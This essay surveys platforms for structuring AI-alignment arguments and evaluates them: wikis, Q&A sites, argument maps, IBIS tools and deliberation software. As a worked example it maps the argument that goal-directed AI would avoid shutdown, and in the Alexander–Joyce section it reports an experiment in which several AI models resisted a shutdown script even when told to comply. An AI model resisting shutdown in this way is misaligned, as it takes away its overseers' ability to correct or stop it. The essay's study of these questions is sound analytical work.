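# Why platforms for structuring AI alignment arguments have struggled, and what worked instead

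## What the platforms were meant to do, and how to tell whether they succeeded

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their makers and users intend. Since the late 1990s, a group of writers and researchers, tiny at first, has argued that failing at this with a sufficiently capable system could be catastrophic. Some of them have also built websites and software to organize the argument: diagrams of claims and counterclaims, encyclopedias of linked concepts, question-and-answer sites, and probability calculators.

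The platforms address a fairly specific kind of catastrophe. AISafety.info's *What is this site about?*, an introductory page on a question-and-answer site for newcomers, limits the subject to extinction-scale dangers from future AI systems that can outsmart people and that act in ways their designers and users did not intend.

To reach that conclusion, someone has to believe that machines will reach human-level ability, that they will pursue goals, that those goals will differ from the intended ones, and that nobody will correct the fault in time. Each step has its own literature. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, tried to draw the whole dispute as one diagram, and its team had to publish the work in instalments. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* lists separate posts on analogies and general assumptions about intelligence, the routes to high-level machine intelligence,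 how suddenly abilities might jump, systems that learn goals of their own in training, safety research, and the ways things could end badly.

It is hard to see where people disagree in a long argument. Suppose an argument has five steps, and two people estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps are true. One person gives every step 90%, so their probability for the conclusion is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. The other agrees on four of the steps but gives the remaining one 20%, and ends at about 13%. If they compare only their conclusions, they will seem to disagree broadly, though they differ on a single claim. That claim is a crux, meaning that a person who changed their mind about it would change their conclusion.

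In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) describe The Uncertain Future, a web application they built partly to help people find the source of a disagreement. Each user entered separate probability distributions for matters such as how long the growth in chip power would continue, how much computation it takes to model a brain, and whether a nuclear war might interrupt progress. Two users who disagreed about AI could look for the component on which they differed and argue about that. A user who knew nothing about nuclear war could adopt the experts' figures shown beside the entry box. Rayhawk and colleagues also worried that people put too much confidence in a single vivid story of the future. They report that for many users, the "mainline" story turned out to hold only a minority of the user's own total probability.

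A more ordinary complaint was that existing work was hard to find. In 2020, Jonas Vollmer recommended a grant for a wiki serving effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who work on AI risk. Vollmer wrote that publications on any one topic were spread across journals, blogs, research agendas and websites. A year later, explaining a second grant, Max Daniel recalled both new and experienced members who missed canonical sources and readable summaries. *External Evaluation of the EA Wiki* (Sempere, 2021) quotes both Vollmer and Daniel.

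Newcomers also raise the same reasonable objections repeatedly. They ask whether a very intelligent machine would see for itself that harming people is wrong, and whether its makers could forbid the dangerous action or switch the machine off. Arbital, a website that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky conceived as a successor to Wikipedia, had pages relevant to each of these objections, which the LessWrong team summarise in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025). The "Orthogonality Thesis" is the claim that an agent of any intelligence can pursue any kind of goal. "Nearest unblocked strategy" is the tendency of a system that is forbidden to do one thing to find the next best thing that nobody thought to forbid. The page on "convergent instrumental strategies" explains why staying switched on helps with a very broad range of goals. The practical case for a reference site is that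 people can write a good answer once and link to it whenever the objection comes up again.

People wanted to organize knowledge long before the AI-risk debate. When Yudkowsky proposed Arbital to the programmer Alexei Andreev in 2014, Andreev looked for earlier software like it. In *Arbital postmortem* (2018), he recalls finding "a huge graveyard of projects". Most were hobby projects, some were serious, and none had succeeded as far as he could tell.

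### Five ways to set out an argument

An argument map is a diagram or outline in which each claim is a separate node and each link states how one claim bears on another, such as "supports" or "objects to". Writers have to split a thought into units, choose a type for each and link them, and readers have to follow links instead of paragraphs. The formalising effort is the work this takes writers beyond putting the thought into prose. Some maps also hold probabilities. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes one that extends an earlier diagram of cruxes by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah and runs in software that accepts probability estimates. The Uncertain Future is an extreme case, because its makers fixed the nodes and links in advance and users could only enter probabilities.

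A wiki of linked explanations gives each concept its own page and links it to the pages a reader needs before and after. Writers must make each page understandable to someone arriving from anywhere, and usually must let strangers edit it. Readers must assemble the larger argument themselves. Arbital's developers tried to make both jobs easier. They called a concept that a page teaches, or that its reader must already know, a requisite, and the software used requisites to work out a reading order. A lens is one of several alternative pages on the same concept, shown as tabs, each with its own author or audience. Someone who would explain the idea differently can add a lens without overwriting anyone's work. Arbital later added votable claims, which are propositions on which readers record a probability or a degree of agreement.

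Forums also host wikis, usually made up of tag pages that each define a concept and list the posts about it. The research group AI Impacts runs a standalone wiki, where its staff document what is known so far about questions about AI's future that matter for decisions.

In a question-and-answer reference, each page answers a question a newcomer might ask. Writers have to guess the questions and describe the field's views rather than their own. The editors of AISafety.info, for example, try to represent all the major positions where safety researchers disagree. Readers only need to bring a question, but they can also help correct mistakes. *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, the site's launch announcement, explains that an edit button on every answer opens a document where anyone can leave comments and suggestions. Much of the writing for such a site is distillation, which means rewriting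 existing research to make it shorter and easier to understand.

A forum holds posts and the comments beneath them, each under its author's name. Writers don't have to change how they write, as long as they can tolerate public replies. Readers have to find the good posts and follow a thread to its end to learn how a dispute turned out. Votes make good posts easier to find. Karma is a user's score, built from other users' votes, and on some forums a high score gives the user's own votes more weight. With agreement votes, users record whether they think a comment is right, separately from whether it is worth reading. The most important forum for AI risk is LessWrong, which began as a site about human rationality.

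The last form is the single-author text, meaning a book, report or long essay in which one person or team controls the order of the argument throughout. The writer must develop the whole argument. Readers need hours to get through it and can't add their objections to the text.

### The projects and their present state

The table shows where eight attempts to organise the AI-risk argument, or a body of knowledge that includes it, stood in late 2026.

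| Project | Dates | Form | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Uncertain Future | Built 2008, released 2009 | Argument map with probabilities | Copies of the front page remain online |
| LessWrong wiki | From 2009 | Wiki, now mostly tag pages in a forum | Live within LessWrong |
| AI Impacts | From 2014 | Wiki of research findings | Wiki online but rarely edited; group still publishes |
| Arbital | 2015–2017 | Wiki of linked explanations | Closed; its pages are on LessWrong |
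| MTAIR | Posts 2021, report 2022 | Argument map with probabilities | No known output since June 2022 |
| AISafety.info | From 2022 | Question-and-answer reference | Live, seeking writers and donations |
| EA Wiki | From 2020 | Wiki, as tag pages in a forum | Online within the EA Forum |
| Longterm Wiki | By 2026 | Wiki written by language models | Live and experimental |

Some of these entries are simplified. The Uncertain Future came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit then called the Singularity Institute. Its developers did most of the work in the summer of 2008 and announced the release in December 2009, according to project notes in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The front page, MIRI's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, still has an invitation for visitors to read what experts expect and then build their own model of the next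 hundred years.

LessWrong staff moved everything of substance from the site's original wiki into the forum's current software, including pages that fitted badly, so that they could eventually shut the old wiki down. *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki* lists 76 pages that became new tags. In February 2025 the team added Arbital's public pages and rebuilt the wiki around them. The rebuilt wiki kept lenses and votable claims as working features, but requisites remain only on the imported pages and are read-only.

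AI Impacts is the hardest to summarize, because the group is still active but its wiki shows little sign of upkeep. In AI Impacts' *Recent Changes*, the wiki's edit log, the latest change under a person's name dates from July 2025, and the one before that from December 2024. Three entries from October 2026 include the removal of one page and the creation of another, but they have no name attached and the software labels them "external edits", so they are poor evidence that anyone is maintaining the wiki. Evidence that the group is still active comes from Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a web page of AI forecasts, which draws on a 2026 AI Impacts report about the group's fourth survey of AI researchers.

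MTAIR's team described their posts as a work in progress, and that description is still at the top of the series. AISafety.info, which the video maker Rob Miles founded, looks healthier because a 2026 copy of its front page has links for people who want to write, code or donate.

### Four tests of success

A website can stay online for years after people lose interest in it, so being online is weak evidence of success. Funders' criteria for failure are less precise but more useful. Max Daniel's main reservation about the EA Wiki was that most similar projects end up barely read, deliver poor content, or lose their editors after a couple of months. He allowed that some were "ambiguous successes". Four questions help to judge such cases.

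One test of a platform's success is whether people other than its founders wrote for it. A reference work that depends on one person stops when that person tires of it, and it contains only what that person knows. The share of the text that outsiders wrote is a much better measure than the number of registered users, which doesn't show who contributed. Sempere reports that volunteers had contributed about 18,000 of the EA Wiki's 115,000 words by September 2021. Arbital at its height had about a dozen regulars who wrote a few pages each week. Every new platform needs readers to attract writers and writers to attract readers.

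Visits are easy to count, but they can be a misleading measure of readership. Andreev recalls in *Arbital postmortem* that Arbital drew between 50 and 200 readers a day at its busiest, but most of them came for the mathematics, redirected from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability on new evidence. We can therefore infer very little from total visits to the site about how many people read the alignment pages.

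One test of a platform is whether anyone kept its pages current. A page on the orthogonality thesis needs little revision from year to year, though even conceptual pages end up with dated vocabulary. Arbital, for example, had a page on "context disaster", a problem that researchers now call misgeneralization. Facts about organisations and machines become outdated much faster. EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*, an EA Wiki page still online in 2026, gives the group's funding as of July 2022. AI Impacts' own page on the capabilities of state-of-the-art AI in 2024 had its latest logged edit in December of that year, so it may be fine as a historical record but is useless as a guide to what AI can do now.

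The most important test is whether anyone used the platform to make a decision or change their mind, but it is also the test with the least evidence. Good evidence would be a grant-maker who names a page as a reason for a grant, a researcher who picks a problem because a map showed it to be a crux, or readers who record a probability before and after reading. Traffic is a weak substitute. Sempere points out that a search engine saves people a lot of time although they spend very little time on it, so hours of reading can understate a wiki's usefulness. Idle browsing can just as easily make a wiki look more useful than it is. The test is fair for MTAIR, whose team hoped their model would help with planning and decisions. AISafety.info aims more modestly to inform people about the risk without advocating any particular policy, so a changed opinion would be enough.

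None of the four measures accuracy. A confidently mistaken page could pass them all.

A platform can attract writers but few readers, or readers but few writers, because writing takes a few committed authors, whereas readership depends on whether a much larger public comes across the result. Introducing a selection of Arbital's pages in *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* (2025), the LessWrong team judge that Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others wrote a lot of high-quality material there, but that most of it never got the readers it deserved. AI Impacts is closer to the reverse. Hardly anyone edits its wiki, but journalists clearly read its findings, or at least the headline figure of a 5% chance of human extinction. The publications it lists as citing its 2023 survey include *New Scientist*, *Semafor*, *Gizmodo* and *Nature Briefing*.

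A platform can also do well on other measures but fall short on upkeep. The Arbital pages now load quickly and have a large forum around them, but the LessWrong team hold edits to the best pages to a higher standard, especially where a page has a single author's voice, which protects good writing but slows revision. An argument map can also be useful without many readers. If only three people ever opened it and one of them moved a research budget because of it, the map would fail on readership but still have done what its makers wanted.

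## How an argument is turned into a map, and what is lost or gained

Mapping an argument requires deciding what kinds of parts it has and how they can connect. Two notations shaped much of the later software. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin published one in 1958, and the planning researchers Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel published the other in 1970.

### Toulmin's scheme

Toulmin believed that philosophers had mistaken a rare kind of argument, the watertight deduction, for the normal kind. Logicians divide an argument into premises and a conclusion, whereas Toulmin used six kinds of part, as Verheij (2009) explains in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*. The parts are easiest to follow as an arguer's answers to a challenger, which is how ICAR, a French linguistics laboratory, presents them on its reference page *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)*.

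Suppose an arguer makes the claim that Harry is a British subject. When a challenger asks what supports this, the arguer offers data, in this case that Harry was born in Bermuda. The challenger then asks why being born in Bermuda would make Harry British. The arguer has to supply a warrant, which is a general rule that justifies the step from data to claim. Here the rule is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. If the challenger doubts the rule, the arguer gives its backing, here the nationality statutes. Because the rule has exceptions, called rebuttals, the claim needs a qualifier such as "presumably". For example, both of Harry's parents might have been aliens, or he might have become an American.

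Harry's birthplace and his parents' nationality both bear on the claim that he is British, but they go in different places in Toulmin's diagram. His birthplace creates a presumption that he is British, while the fact that his parents were not aliens only removes one way for that presumption to fail. A person mapping someone else's argument has to sort every fact like this, usually without the speaker's help.

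Speakers rarely state their warrants, so the mapper has to write those too, and the choice of warrant affects which conclusion a fact supports. ICAR gives a second warrant for the same fact: Bermuda is hot and humid for much of the year, so Harry presumably knows how to behave in a humid climate. The mapper also has to decide where to stop, since a challenger can question the backing as well.

Rebuttals are the hardest part to map. Verheij finds that an objector could target any of five statements: the datum, the claim, the warrant, the particular step from this datum to this claim, or the application of the warrant to this case. Reed and Rowe (2005), in *Toulmin Diagrams in Theory & Practice*, use an example from the philosopher John Pollock to show why the target matters. An object looks red, so presumably it is red. Then you learn that a red lamp is shining on it. This undermines your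 reason for thinking the object is red, without giving you a reason to think it is some other colour. Pollock called this an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. A map with only one kind of "objects to" arrow shows both in the same way.

Reed and Rowe ran into this problem because they wanted their program, Araucaria, to convert Toulmin diagrams into ordinary box-and-arrow maps and back. Box-and-arrow maps distinguish linked premises, which support a conclusion only together, from convergent ones, which support it independently. These maps have no separate category for a warrant, so the rule about Harry's nationality becomes one more linked premise, and the statutes behind the rule look like any other evidence for a premise.

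Converting in the other direction is also awkward, because Toulmin's layout typically has one datum and one warrant, so an argument with three linked premises doesn't fit. Reed and Rowe allowed extra warrants, which they admitted was "a little strange". They considered several ways to draw a rebuttal and settled on adding an unstated premise that denies the exception. Araucaria stores a statement's role in each notation separately to avoid losing the analyst's decisions.

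### Issues, positions and arguments

Kunz and Rittel designed the issue-based information system (IBIS) for planning, where people argue about what to do at least as often as about what is true. In IBIS, an issue is a question, a position is a possible answer to it, and an argument is a reason for or against a position.

The user first decides how to word the question. "Will advanced AI systems resist shutdown?" can be answered yes or no, while "How can engineers make sure that they can shut an AI system down?" calls for a list of designs and takes the danger for granted. The user then has to decide whether a remark is an answer or a reason. "Engineers can train the system to accept shutdown" is an answer to the second question, but it is a reason for answering no to the first.

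The mapmaker also has to decide how to record an objection to an argument. In gIBIS, a software version of IBIS that Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman described in 1988, arguments attach only to positions, so someone who doubts an argument has to open a new issue about it.

IBIS suits meetings better than Toulmin's scheme does because nobody has to stop and formulate a warrant. But the reasoning within each argument stays in prose. If four premises jointly support a conclusion, they can all sit in one node, and a reader who rejects only the third has no obvious place to say so.

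### The shutdown argument as a map

The argument that an AI with almost any long-term goal has reason to avoid shutdown is short enough to map in full. In prose it might go like this.

Suppose a capable AI system has a long-term goal, such as curing a disease, making paperclips or keeping a power grid stable for fifty years. Whatever the goal is, the system can usually do more for it while running than while switched off. So it has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if its makers never gave it a wish to survive. It will notice that reason and will probably act on it.

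The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general version in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called it the instrumental convergence thesis. Certain means, such as self-preservation, help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put it more briefly, in a line that appears in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025): "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead".

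As a map, the paragraph becomes six statements:

1. The system has a long-term goal.
2. For almost any long-term goal, a system is more likely to achieve the goal if it stays on.
3. So the system has a reason to avoid shutdown. (Statements 1 and 2 jointly support this.)
4. The system recognises that reason.
5. Nothing else the system cares about outweighs that reason.
6. So the system will probably avoid shutdown. (Statements 3, 4 and 5 jointly support this.)

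The philosopher David Thorstad raises two objections in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which belong on the same map:

- Objection A: a system can have many goals at once, and some of them, such as respect for what people want, may count against staying on.
- Objection B: a request to shut down is itself evidence that carrying on would turn out badly.

The map's claim that nothing outweighs the reason to stay on is missing from the paragraph, which goes straight from having a reason to acting on it. Probably the best thing about mapping is that whoever draws the map has to notice this gap and write the missing premise, which a reader can then reject without rejecting anything else.

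Bostrom's original sentence contains the same slide. It uses the word "implying", which is easy to miss, to move from what would help an agent to what agents are likely to do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad splits the sentence into two claims and denies that the first implies the second. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

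Whoever maps the argument must also decide whether "almost any" means most of the goals that someone could describe or most of the goals that training is likely to produce. Different evidence bears on each reading. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers goals in general by asking what follows if an agent's basic desires are random, and finds some biases, including one towards preserving those desires.

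Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár study what training might produce. They assume that an AI is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that would have led it to behave perfectly in training. Under this assumption, they construct situations in which the AI will very probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that training on some cases teaches a model about similar ones, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake. His objection applies only if "almost any goal" is a claim about the results of training. A mapper has to decide whether it is in order to attach the objection in the right place, while a prose writer can leave the question open.

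"Goal" is also ambiguous, and its meaning determines which claim Objection A challenges. If it means one goal among several, staying on may well help with that goal, but the objection is that something else may matter more, which challenges the claim that nothing outweighs the reason to stay on. If it means everything the system cares about taken together, the objection challenges the claim that staying on helps, since what serves one goal may harm the rest.

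Objection B is harder to place. Thorstad compares the system to his dog, which would like to eat something unmentionable that it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down can change the picture in at least three ways:

- The request may be a sign that the system's plan is going wrong, so that staying on would no longer serve the goal. This attacks statement 2.
- The people making the request may be mistaken, but the system may believe them and so no longer see a reason to stay on. This attacks statement 4.
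- The system may care about following people's wishes for their own sake, which gives it a reason to comply that could outweigh the rest. This attacks statement 5.

The objection is a single sentence with three targets. In a strict tree, each statement sits under exactly one other, so the mapper has to choose one target or make three copies. With copies, someone who answers the objection in one place leaves it unanswered in the other two.

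A defender could answer both objections by arguing that the system will care very little about what people want. Thorstad accepts that this would help but says it needs an argument of its own. On a map, that one reply has to sit beneath both Objection A and Objection B, so a tree again can't represent the argument, even though it has fewer than ten statements.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues from six premises that AI systems seeking power could cause a catastrophe. According to Thorstad, defenders of this argument use instrumental convergence to support two of the six premises, that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones and that some misaligned systems will seek power.

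Kialo, a debate site that arranges claims in nested lists of pros and cons, permits such cross-links. Jeuris (2018), in *Socratrees*, reports that people hardly use the feature, and observes that a statement has to make sense outside its original context before anyone can reuse it. "The system recognises that reason" does not, so someone would have to rewrite it first. Araucaria was stricter in 2005, allowing each proposition only one direct counterclaim, so the two objections to the claim that staying on helps could not both attach to it.

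Toulmin's scheme represents Objection B better than the numbered map, where the objection appears to contradict statement 2. In Toulmin's scheme, the system's goal is the datum, the general usefulness of staying on is the warrant, and a shutdown request is a rebuttal, an exception under which the warrant no longer applies. This is closer to what Thorstad means, since he doesn't deny that staying on is generally useful. But the scheme has no natural place for the intermediate conclusion that the system has a reason to avoid shutdown, unless the mapper chains two complete diagrams together.

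### Why people resist the extra work

The shutdown map shows that the extra work of mapping an argument, compared with writing it in prose, goes beyond typing. The mapper had to settle the meaning of "goal" in statement 2 before knowing that Objection A would depend on it. If the objection had turned up a month later, someone would have had to reword the statement and then check everything attached to it.

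In *Formality Considered Harmful*, Shipman and Marshall (1999) discuss a variety of interactive systems that they had built or watched people use. They trace a number of unexpected problems with these systems to users' unwillingness or inability to make structure, content or procedures explicit. People often have to specify the structure of their material while they are still working it out. If they choose a type early, they may end up defending it or working around it. Users also rely on tacit knowledge, which they can use but can't readily put into words.

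Tacit knowledge is hard to map, which is a serious problem for arguments about AI. A researcher may distrust the shutdown argument because it resembles other neat theoretical arguments that came to nothing. That distrust may be correct and based on years of experience, but it is not an objection to any numbered statement. If the map only accepts objections to specific statements, the researcher will either invent such an objection or stop contributing.

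Shipman and Marshall would keep some formal structure, which they think computer systems can't avoid. They suggest letting people write freely and add structure later, with software that proposes it or uses structure the user never declared. They also want designers to demand only as much formality as the user's situation justifies. Their paper reflects on experience and doesn't measure the burden on users. The trials of argument-mapping tools with users are better evidence of how much people gain in return.

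### The dispute between Alexander and Joyce

Scott Alexander, who gives grants through his blog Astral Codex Ten, regularly receives applications from people who want to map arguments or improve debate. He always turns them down, and he explained why in May 2026 in *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*.

One of Alexander's complaints is about the diagram format. Suppose someone says that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if everyone agrees, nothing follows until they know how large the harm was, what the benefits were, which lockdown they are discussing and how to compare one person's loss with another's gain. Someone else might oppose lockdowns on civil-rights grounds however the harms and benefits compare. He thinks that adding more circles helps a little, but that the user soon ends up struggling with the format.

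The shutdown argument has the same gap. Thorstad points out that systems that avoid shutdown in a wide range of situations may not avoid it when continuing to run would cause a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals they might have. A critic could therefore accept all six statements on the map and still reject how people use them.

Alexander's deeper complaint is that disputes rarely come from a false fact or a named fallacy. He recalls a panel on why people disagree about AI risk. The closest it came to an answer was that some people put a lot of weight on a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress suddenly speeds up, while others distrust theory and expect things to change slowly, as they usually do. Neither group had made a mistake that a map could flag.

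Research on shutdown is a good test of this. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply.

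Thorstad accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but denies that we can learn much about catastrophes from one task with no serious harm at stake. Someone more worried could accept every number and still treat the result as an early warning. A map could usefully show that they disagree only about the link from the experiment to the prediction, and they could put probabilities on the links to record how far apart they are. But they could not learn from the map how strong the link ought to be. Alexander is right about that, though he underrates how much time people waste before they discover where they differ.

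Alexander also doubts that these tools have a market. A debate app, like a dating app, is useless until enough people have joined for each user to find a willing partner. He thinks most people who seem to enjoy arguing online really enjoy taking shots at opponents. He admits that he doesn't like arguing online either, and that he likes writing posts in which he says he is right.

Jamie Joyce runs the Society Library, a non-profit that maps public controversies, and by her own count has looked at about 168 such projects. She replied with *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, which the language model Claude rewrote in Alexander's style, as a joke. Joyce agrees that an app won't fix arguments between strangers, but says her maps are for people outside the dispute, such as a city council member who has to vote tomorrow and hasn't read the research.

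Joyce's main example is a map of the debate over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant. Her team extracted 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from over 5,000 references, including seismic safety hearings and activists' TikTok videos. The work took about 8,000 hours and was still unfinished when the grant ran out. The map is too large to display on one screen. These figures come from Joyce's own organisation.

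The reply is a good answer to the complaint about missing users, since a reference work doesn't need two opponents to turn up at the same moment. It is also a partial answer to the lockdown objection, because each question about magnitudes or values can become a node with its own evidence. The Society Library uses more than twenty types of link, including "qualifies", "presupposes" and "makes less probable", so its maps can show far more than the link between a premise and a conclusion.

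But all this detail makes formalising an argument even more laborious. By Joyce's figures, each item on the Diablo Canyon map took about 80 minutes, even with trained staff. She reports that her organisation now uses AI to help build maps ten times as large, which should reduce the labour, though readers still have to navigate the finished map.

Joyce concedes almost completely on the weighing of evidence. She agrees that real cruxes are usually about how to weigh different kinds of evidence, and that no map will persuade someone who doesn't want to change their mind. She hopes people will eventually run calculations on the maps using probabilities or other weights, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

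Joyce's historical argument is also weaker than it looks. Alexander had written that two thousand years of arguing had produced no such tool. Joyce answers that Plato's dialogues and Aquinas's objections and replies are argument maps in prose. If so, they mostly show how much structure good prose can convey without typed links. Her other example of success is Wikipedia, which she concedes is not an argument map.

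Joyce does list people who have used the Society Library's work. A mediator brought it in to help cities with ballot decisions, a senator and a think tank asked it which policy they should pass, and OpenAI's policy team asked for maps. But this list is also her own account, it consists mostly of requests, and she doesn't name a decision that a map changed. She says she was never trying to sell the maps themselves, and that clients can get the work as a report, legislation, a decision-making model or a chatbot. That suggests the map is mainly a research file for whoever writes the briefing, and 8,000 hours is a lot of work for that purpose.

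## What happened when people were given argument-mapping tools

Researchers began giving argument-mapping software to working engineers in the late 1980s, and later gave it to students, paid volunteers and online communities. Few people used it for long, and those who did usually had help or were paid.

### From gIBIS to a hired mapmaker

The creators of gIBIS, the software version of IBIS, expected engineering teams to run it themselves. Engineers would enter their questions, options and decisions during a meeting, producing a record called a design rationale. Anyone changing the product years later could use it to look up the reasons for the design. In *Facilitated Hypertext for Collective Sensemaking*, Conklin, Selvin and colleagues (2003) recall assuming that software would make this easy enough for teams to do on the fly. They thought that if disciplined engineers adopted it, lawyers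 and policy designers might follow.

Users of gIBIS and a similar system called NoteCards soon began to complain. Many found that splitting ideas into nodes, each with its own name and type, got in the way of thinking, and that the maps were hard to change afterwards. In 1994, Simon Buckingham Shum and a colleague surveyed the evidence and found little sign that the tools were usable or useful, given how much work had gone into building them.

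Clumsy software was only part of the problem. Buckingham Shum also studied videos of software designers learning a related notation, which sorts a discussion into questions, options and criteria. *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale* (Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues, 2005) reports that the beginners had to do four things at once: separate ideas that had come out bundled together, decide what type each one was, give it a short name and link it to the rest. They were working on paper, so better software would not have removed any of these tasks.

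gIBIS did have some limited success in one industrial case study, although staff elsewhere in the organisation resisted the maps as a way of communicating. That was encouraging enough for Conklin and others to launch a commercial successor, QuestMap, in the early 1990s. It eventually failed in the market, but a few customers used it heavily. CogNexus Institute's *Dedicated to Building Shared Understanding of Wicked Problems*, a page listing Conklin's papers, describes about 50 users in the environmental affairs division of Southern California Edison, an electricity company, who used QuestMap continuously for ten years. Conklin founded the institute and sold the method, so this is an interested account. Still, a division of a power company is unlikely to keep using a program for a decade if it gets nothing out of it.

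Even keen users of QuestMap left some of its best features unused. One feature let the same node appear in several maps, so that a correction in one place updated all the others. Most users never understood this feature, which is much like the cross-linking that Kialo's users mostly ignore. The exceptions were Albert Selvin, who worked at a telephone company, and Maarten Sierhuis, and the two built their own method around it. *Supporting Collaborative Analysis and Design with Hypertext Functionality* (Selvin, 1999) gives the example of a point in meeting minutes that can become an action item and then reappear in somebody's task list, a design model and a test plan.

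Selvin, Sierhuis, Conklin and Buckingham Shum then dropped the idea that everyone should map, and developed Compendium. One trained person builds the map on a projected screen while the others talk, and checks with them that each node is right, so nobody else needs to know the notation. After the meeting, the same person can turn the map into documents the organisation already uses, such as a requirements specification or a process diagram.

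This worked much better. Conklin and colleagues counted more than 60 projects by 2003, including a school district's argument over how to redistribute its pupils, the launch of a telemarketing campaign, and a company's contingency plan for the year-2000 computer bug. By 2005, the total had passed 100, and people had downloaded the software over 3,500 times.

The main difficulty was training. Conklin and colleagues estimate that becoming an expert takes three to six months. A two-day course was enough to prepare people for calmer meetings with a ready-made list of questions, but Buckingham Shum and colleagues admit that not everyone who took it went on to use the method at work.

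Both papers report that mapping usefully slowed meetings down and made conflicts less personal. After a while, participants became unhappy if the facilitator failed to map something they had said, because they knew a point on the screen would be harder to ignore when the group came to decide. These benefits are plausible, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal, as Buckingham Shum and colleagues acknowledge. Neither paper compares mapped meetings with unmapped meetings run by an equally skilled chair, so some of the benefits may have come from the facilitator.

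### Who does the work and who benefits

In *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (1988), the computer scientist Jonathan Grudin argued that software for groups kept disappointing the people who paid for it partly because the people who benefit from an application are often not the people who must do extra work to support it. ("CSCW" stands for computer-supported cooperative work.) A program that finds a free hour for a meeting, for instance, mostly helps whoever calls the meeting, but it works only if everyone else keeps their calendar up to date.

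gIBIS fits this description closely. The engineer in the design meeting had to do the splitting, naming and linking, at the moment when it was most disruptive. The benefit, if there was one, went to whoever maintained the product later. Buckingham Shum and colleagues apply Grudin's argument to their own field and conclude that no designer will do this out of altruism, for a stranger who may never need it.

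Compendium made argument mapping more worthwhile for participants. A facilitator, usually paid, does the extra work, and participants benefit from the map during the session. The record for future readers is a by-product.

Group software can succeed even if Grudin's argument is right. Grudin's *Groupware and Social Dynamics* (1994) noted that email and bulletin boards had done well while few other products had. On a bulletin board, the person who does the small amount of work to post a question also gets the answer. Duckert and Bjørn (2024), in *Revisiting Grudin's eight challenges for developers of groupware technologies 30 years later*, observed two companies and found that staff now treat group software as essential infrastructure. An employer can also tell people to keep their calendars up to date. A public website has no such authority over its volunteers, so it has a much bigger problem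 when some people do the work and others benefit.

### Strangers in a public debate

Public consultations seemed well suited to argument maps because they attract many people who repeat each other's points. Mark Klein and Luca Iandoli designed a system for this at MIT, first called the Collaboratorium and later the Deliberatorium. Forums sort posts by time, which scatters comments on the same question. The Deliberatorium sorted them by issue, which should reduce noise and make the discussion easier to navigate.

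Systems like this have not spread. Krauthoff and colleagues (2016) found that no attempt to improve on forums for online argument had had a major practical impact. They suggest that forums succeed because people can hold very complex arguments there using only statements and replies, which everybody already understands. In *Providing Argument Support for E-Participation* (2009), a paper on government consultations, Macintosh, Gordon and Renton were unsure whether many members of the public had the critical-thinking skills to deliberate on complex issues.

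De Liddo and Strube (2021) devoted a conference paper, *Understanding Failures and Potentials of Argumentation Tools for Public Deliberation*, to the failure of these tools. In *BCause*, Anastasiou and De Liddo (2023) attribute it mainly to poor usability and the lack of room for people to tell a story in their own way. They describe an "argumentative winter", in which people distrust the tools because they are hard to learn and not very engaging.

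Their own tool, BCause, was meant to keep the structure but require much less effort. It arranges a discussion as IBIS does. Before adding an argument, users move a slider to show how far they agree with the position. They can also fill in a card about whether the position is trustworthy, polarised or worth prioritising, and reply directly to one another.

To test these features, Anastasiou and De Liddo recruited 216 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $10 an hour. They split the participants into twelve discussions of 18 people, three for each of four versions of the tool. Each discussion started with six posts, and everyone had to contribute at least twice. The participants then answered 20 questions about how engaging the discussion was and how well they had understood it.

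The answers showed no statistically significant differences between the versions. Anastasiou and De Liddo then drew each discussion as a network of points joined by interactions, with the results in the table below. The figures are averages over three discussions, and a separate group is a cluster of points with no interactions linking it to the rest. The last column does not count people, since the networks average 20 to 23.3 points and only 18 people were recruited for each discussion.

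| Version | Average links per point | Separate groups | Points in largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat in time order | 2.68 | 2.00 | 15.67 |
| Positions and arguments | 3.40 | 1.00 | 21.00 |
| The same, with slider and cards | 4.18 | 1.00 | 20.67 |
| The same, with direct replies | 4.29 | 1.67 | 22.67 |

Anastasiou and De Liddo conclude that structure makes a discussion more cohesive and less polarised. The claim about cohesion is reasonable, although the later versions also gave people more ways to interact, so some extra links were to be expected. The claim about polarisation is weaker, because none of the 20 questions measured whether people's opinions had moved closer together.

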